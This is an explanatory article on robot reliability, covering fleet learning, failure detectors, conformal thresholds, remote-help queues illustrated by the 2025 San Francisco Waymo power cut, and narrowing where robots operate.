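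FERT did better than the team's own versions of RECAP and of Physical Intelligence's faster method, by about 12 points on average. That comparison is less informative, since RECAP ran for only one round and the other method used only one robot. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot practised for the same time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and it's unclear whether the improvement came from the extra robots or the extra hours of practice.

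The tests used new robots on familiar tasks. The results show that practice can make a robot reliable at a task it has rehearsed, but they don't show that it can handle a kitchen no robot in the fleet has entered. Pooling experience across the fleet helps in new kitchens only if the robots already work in places as varied as those they will encounter later.

Other groups have pooled experience into one policy for several tasks. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) reports using 16 two-armed robots and some human takeovers to reach an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which robots stream their recordings to a central server and receive updated policies while they work.

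### Keeping old skills

Training on new experience can damage skills that the new data doesn't exercise. If a robot trains on a month of handling stacked plates, its weights are adjusted for that task, and nothing in the loss preserves its ability to fold towels.

Teams use several methods to limit how far a policy drifts from what it learned earlier. Amin and colleagues start every round of training from the pretrained model, because the policy drifted when they continued from the previous round's version. Zhu and colleagues mix old recordings into every batch of corrections. In their last stage of training, they freeze the policy and learn only a bounded adjustment to it, so setting the adjustment to zero restores the old behaviour exactly. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the real demonstrations.

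Separate specialists avoid the conflict between tasks, but a household robot would need many of them. Physical Intelligence instead trained the general π0.7 model partly on recordings of its robots practising with RECAP, which helped π0.7 match the specialists. So one model can combine several practised skills, at least when the company retrains it on all the data together.

Any update still needs testing, and small losses are hard to detect. By the same formula as before, detecting a fall in success from 98% to 96% takes about 1,140 attempts with each version. A laboratory with one robot would need weeks. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each clear three tables a day could do it in a day, with half of them on the new version. If the update did lower success by that much, the test would cause about 30 additional failures.

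## Recognising unfamiliar states and limiting where the robot works

No company can record every state its robot will meet, but the robot doesn't have to act in every state. If it can recognise when its training doesn't cover the state it is in, it can stop, ask a person for help or leave the dish alone. The company can also keep the robot away from places where unfamiliar states are common.

Limiting where robots work is already effective in warehouses, where picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time. Recognising unfamiliar states is less reliable. Detectors from 2025 and 2026 catch many failures on familiar tasks but fewer on new ones, where they are needed most. Asking for help can also fail, as it did in San Francisco in December 2025, when many driverless taxis asked at once.

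### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

In a new kitchen, nearly every camera image is unfamiliar, yet the robot may handle most of them well. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector of the same name, argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive for general-purpose policies, because they often face new tasks. Robots also fail in familiar states. In Cowling's experiment, some arms never started moving, even though they were in much the same state as at the start of many demonstrations.

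Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a robot's 1,000 attempts contain something unfamiliar, and that the robot fails in 30 of those and in 40 of the other 800. An alarm that went off whenever something was unfamiliar would catch 30 of the 70 failures and interrupt 170 attempts that would have succeeded.

One remedy is to check whether the unfamiliar thing matters. The method in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first looks for anomalies in the camera images, then uses a vision-language model to filter out the harmless ones. Its accuracy at detecting failures was about 17% higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

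### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how far the current state is from the training data. Distances between raw images mean little, so the software compares the policy's internal signals, $f$, just before they become actions. If $\mu$ is the average of these signals over the training data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

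$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu).$$

Suppose two signals have a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is about 4. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, $D^2$ is 80, because that combination hardly ever occurred in training.

Other detectors measure disagreement, for example between several networks trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar near the data, where they all learned the same answers, and to diverge elsewhere. Running several large models at once takes a lot of compute, so researchers often sample several actions from one model instead. But *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that policies which sample their actions behave more randomly by design. If a policy sometimes grips a plate's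 left edge and sometimes its right, its sampled actions will differ even though both grips work.

A version that takes less compute compares the unused end of each action chunk with the start of the next one, which covers the same moments. If the two repeatedly differ by a lot, the policy keeps changing its plan.

The third approach trains a separate network to predict failure. SAFE's predictor receives the policy's internal signals and learns from recorded attempts, each labelled only as a success or a failure. In one set of simulated tasks, the signals from failing attempts clustered in the same region across different tasks. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through an attempt, the signals moved into that region.

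### How well they work

*SAFE* compares all three approaches on four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. The table shows the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing:

| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to earlier attempts, best version | 81% | 74% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
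| Trained failure predictor | 81% | 78% |

The performance of the distance methods drops most on new tasks, where every attempt is far from the training data whether or not it is going well. On one benchmark, the Mahalanobis version fell from 88% to 53%.

The share of failures detected depends on the alarm threshold, so these percentages do not give it directly. If the scores of failed and successful attempts follow bell curves of equal width, 78% means that a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate catches about 42% of failures. For a robot that fails in 10 of every 100 attempts, this threshold would catch about four failures, miss six and raise nine false alarms. A threshold with a 20% false-alarm rate would catch about six failures and interrupt 18 good attempts. The comparison also uses the highest score in the whole attempt, so an alarm after the glass has broken counts as a detection.

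*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors that need no recorded failures, one using Mahalanobis distance and the other the mismatch between action chunks. Each policy made about 80 attempts at each of six real tasks, and the detectors were scored on precision, the share of alarms that were real failures, averaged over all detection rates. With π0.5 on a precise task with blocks, mismatch scored 0.95 and distance 0.73. With X-VLA, a smaller policy, on a long task with drawers, mismatch scored 0.83 and distance 0.90. Raising an alarm whenever either detector did was the most dependable choice across tasks, though its score ranged from 1.00 for X-VLA on a kitchen task to 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups.

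Speed also matters. In the *SAFE* tests, sampling ten actions instead of one made the policy π0 take about 1.5 times as long per decision, while SAFE's own predictor added less than a millisecond. The chunk comparison is quick to compute but slow to react, because each update gives the newest mismatch a weight of only 10%. If the mismatch suddenly jumps, the score needs seven updates to move halfway to the new level. At the rate π0.7 makes decisions, that would take two to three and a half seconds, which is too slow for the robot to catch a falling glass.

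Some newer detectors combine several signals. The detector in *VLA-Scope* (2026) also uses the opening image and the instruction to estimate what kind of shift the robot faces.

Knowing the type of failure would also help, since a robot can retry a missed grasp but needs a person's help when it has the wrong object. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether the type of failure can be identified from a policy's internal signals. On real robots, the version that did best on familiar tasks identified the right type 57% of the time on those tasks but only 16% on new ones. Another version scored 54% on familiar tasks and 22% on new ones. Random guessing would score 20%.

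### Setting the threshold from calibration runs

Every detector needs a score threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits false alarms, whatever the distribution of the scores.

The company collects $n$ successful attempts that it did not use to train the detector and notes the highest score in each. It then chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position

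$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, as in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026). With 99 attempts and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If $S_{n+1}$ is the highest score in a new successful attempt, then

$$P(S_{n+1} > \hat q) \le \alpha.$$

If the new attempt comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The attempt triggers a false alarm only if its score lands in the top five.

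The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. With 19 attempts and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the highest score in the set. With fewer attempts, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no finite threshold provides the guarantee.

SAFE uses a version with a separate limit for each moment of the attempt, since scores normally change as a task proceeds. *FailureSpot* (2026) does the same. Seligmann and colleagues use one limit for the whole attempt, because their drawer task varies too much in length for limits set at fixed times.

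The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. For one particular set of 99, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 2% to 10%. The guarantee also puts no limit on missed failures. For example, a detector that gave every attempt the same score would raise no false alarms but would miss every failure.

### When the new kitchen breaks the guarantee

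The ranking argument requires the attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new one could just as well have been any of the others. An attempt in a new kitchen breaks this condition if its scores tend to be higher. The guarantee can also fail in the old kitchen, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour among the causes.

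A theorem in *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper about training language models, limits the damage:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + d_{TV} + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If $d_{TV}$ is 0.3 and there are 99 calibration attempts, a nominal rate of 5% could become 36%. The company can't know $d_{TV}$ without data from the new kitchen.

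If the company knows how the distribution has changed, it can weight each calibration attempt by its density ratio, as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* does. Suppose stacked plates appear in one of the 99 calibration attempts but in 20% of attempts in the new home. That one attempt would carry about a fifth of the total weight, so its score alone could set the threshold. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of estimating density ratios has limited these methods. The paper contrasts them with methods that adjust after errors, for example by raising the threshold a little after each false alarm. Those methods don't need density ratios, but the owner experiences the errors before they adjust.

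Other repairs use data from the new setting that isn't labelled as success or failure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) estimates from such data how much of the guarantee is lost and recovers part of it. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own predictions as labels. In image classification, this recovered some of the lost reliability but made the answers vaguer, with more candidate labels per image. For a robot, the equivalent would be a higher threshold, so more failures would be missed.

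The most direct fix is to recalibrate in each new place, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests for clinics with different scanners or patients. A robot that clears three tables a day would need about a week to collect 19 successful attempts, and someone would have to watch it and confirm each success. The new threshold would apply only to that kitchen, and would no longer hold if the family bought new plates.

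Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, prepare for the shift in advance. They add distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions, run the policy again under the altered conditions, and use these attempts both to train SAFE's predictor and to calibrate it. They then test it under stronger changes, which on the real arm include new objects, new tasks, different lighting and unusual starting poses. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught and has a maximum of 1. Each figure is an average over nine threshold settings:

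| Policy and setting | SAFE | With altered attempts | Alarm in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The altered attempts helped in all four cases, but with π0 on the real arm, a permanent alarm would still have scored higher, at 0.73. A permanent alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and 0.73 implies that about 58% of these attempts failed. Any detector that caught every failure would have scored at least 0.73, so this one must have missed many of them at some settings. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a predictor trained in simulation and calibrated on the real robot beat one trained only on real attempts, which makes the method cheaper.

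Like collecting demonstrations one factor at a time, this repair covers only the changes that somebody thought of making.

### Asking for help

After an alarm, the robot can stop, back up and try again, or ask a person for help. Stopping is usually safe for an arm above a table, but less safe when the arm is holding a full jug over a child's plate. A person who takes over also provides a correction for the next round of training.

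The supervisor could be another model. Anthropic tested language models that oversee a vision-language-action policy and can overrule it. Newer models recognised more of the actions that would fail. The supervised robot still did slightly worse overall than the policy alone, but the strongest models helped on tasks the policy couldn't do by itself.

The detector in the earlier example raises about 13 alarms per 100 attempts. If each alarm sends a request to a human helper, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each clear three tables a day would send about 390 requests a day. At two minutes each, these would take 13 hours of work, which two people could handle if the requests were spread evenly over their shifts. Two people would not be enough when one event makes many robots request help at the same moment.

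### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a vehicle sometimes sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that it can go.

In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Some signals were dark by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some vehicles waited at intersections for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

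Waymo's vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the vehicle drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to move it. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

The effects on the city were worse than those totals show. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

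The vehicles could handle a dark traffic signal, which was a familiar state, but Waymo had not prepared for hundreds of vehicles meeting dark signals on the same evening. Waymo (2026) reports that two months later it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which is plenty when requests for help are independent of each other.

A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm the agents. Suppose ten agents cover the city and each request takes a minute. At 300 requests an hour, about five are open at any time, and more than ten are open only 1.4% of the time. If a power cut triples the rate to 900 an hour, the agents can answer only 600. After 55 minutes, 275 vehicles are waiting, and a vehicle joining the queue will wait about 27 minutes. Each stationary taxi also blocks traffic, which creates new difficult situations for the others. The legal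 scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggested that such jams are hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The design also contributed, because it required an answer from a person in situations the vehicles could mostly handle, so many of the requests were in effect false alarms. Waymo's changes address both problems. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now alerts staff, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests.

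Even after those changes, Waymo vehicles were part of another gridlock on the Fourth of July, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

Household robots would have the same weakness. A power cut at dinner time would darken thousands of kitchens at once, and a faulty software update could make every robot in the fleet ask for help on the same evening.

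### Shrinking the state space

Designers can also prevent unfamiliar states instead of detecting them. In the earlier count, 20 factors with five values each gave $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ combinations. Fixing 15 of those factors by bolting down the arm, controlling the light and using one kind of bin leaves $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. At 30 seconds per combination, a company could record them all in 26 hours.

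Regulators and makers of driverless cars call the conditions in which a car is permitted to drive its operational design domain. They can define it by area, type of road, weather or speed, and narrow it when something goes wrong. But a boundary on a map can't exclude temporary conditions. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after trouble in construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes the software update for closures and construction that preceded the cars' return at the end of July. On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that Waymo had been ordered to leave the freeways, again after encounters with construction zones.

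Robots that handle objects show the benefit of restriction most clearly. In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. Roboticists told them that warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles thousands of kinds of item, from books to bags of sweets. But it works where no people are present, between storage compartments built to suit it, and calls a person in the rare cases it can't manage.

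Their ratings for household tasks were much lower:

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Works in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | No robot does the whole job |
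| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in the lab | No robot removes the bag from an indoor bin or closes it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in the lab | Spills, and no tests on new plants |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Only separate skills, such as grilling meat |

Within a single chore such as folding laundry, restricting a robot to one type of item can make it reliable. A Dyna Robotics robot that folded only napkins folded more than 850 in a 24-hour run, with a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients, and 99% passed quality checks. But the company had no commercial robot for folding a family's mixed laundry.

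Newer results in homes are better, though uneven. In April, Ticong (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots failed at 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index. In September, Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of its attempts at chores in unfamiliar homes. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" robots without a sense of touch. Within months, they passed his test, which included turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Rivière and Denain estimate Physical Intelligence's average success rate on these challenges at about 52%, so a robot can complete a challenge and still fail nearly half of its attempts.

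A family won't rebuild its kitchen around a robot, but the company can set conditions for the robot's use. It could supply the tub, mount a lamp on the robot, register the household's dishes in advance and let the robot work only when nobody is in the room. The last rule excludes every state that involves a person, including the one where the child reaches for a glass. It also means the table stays uncleared until everyone has left.
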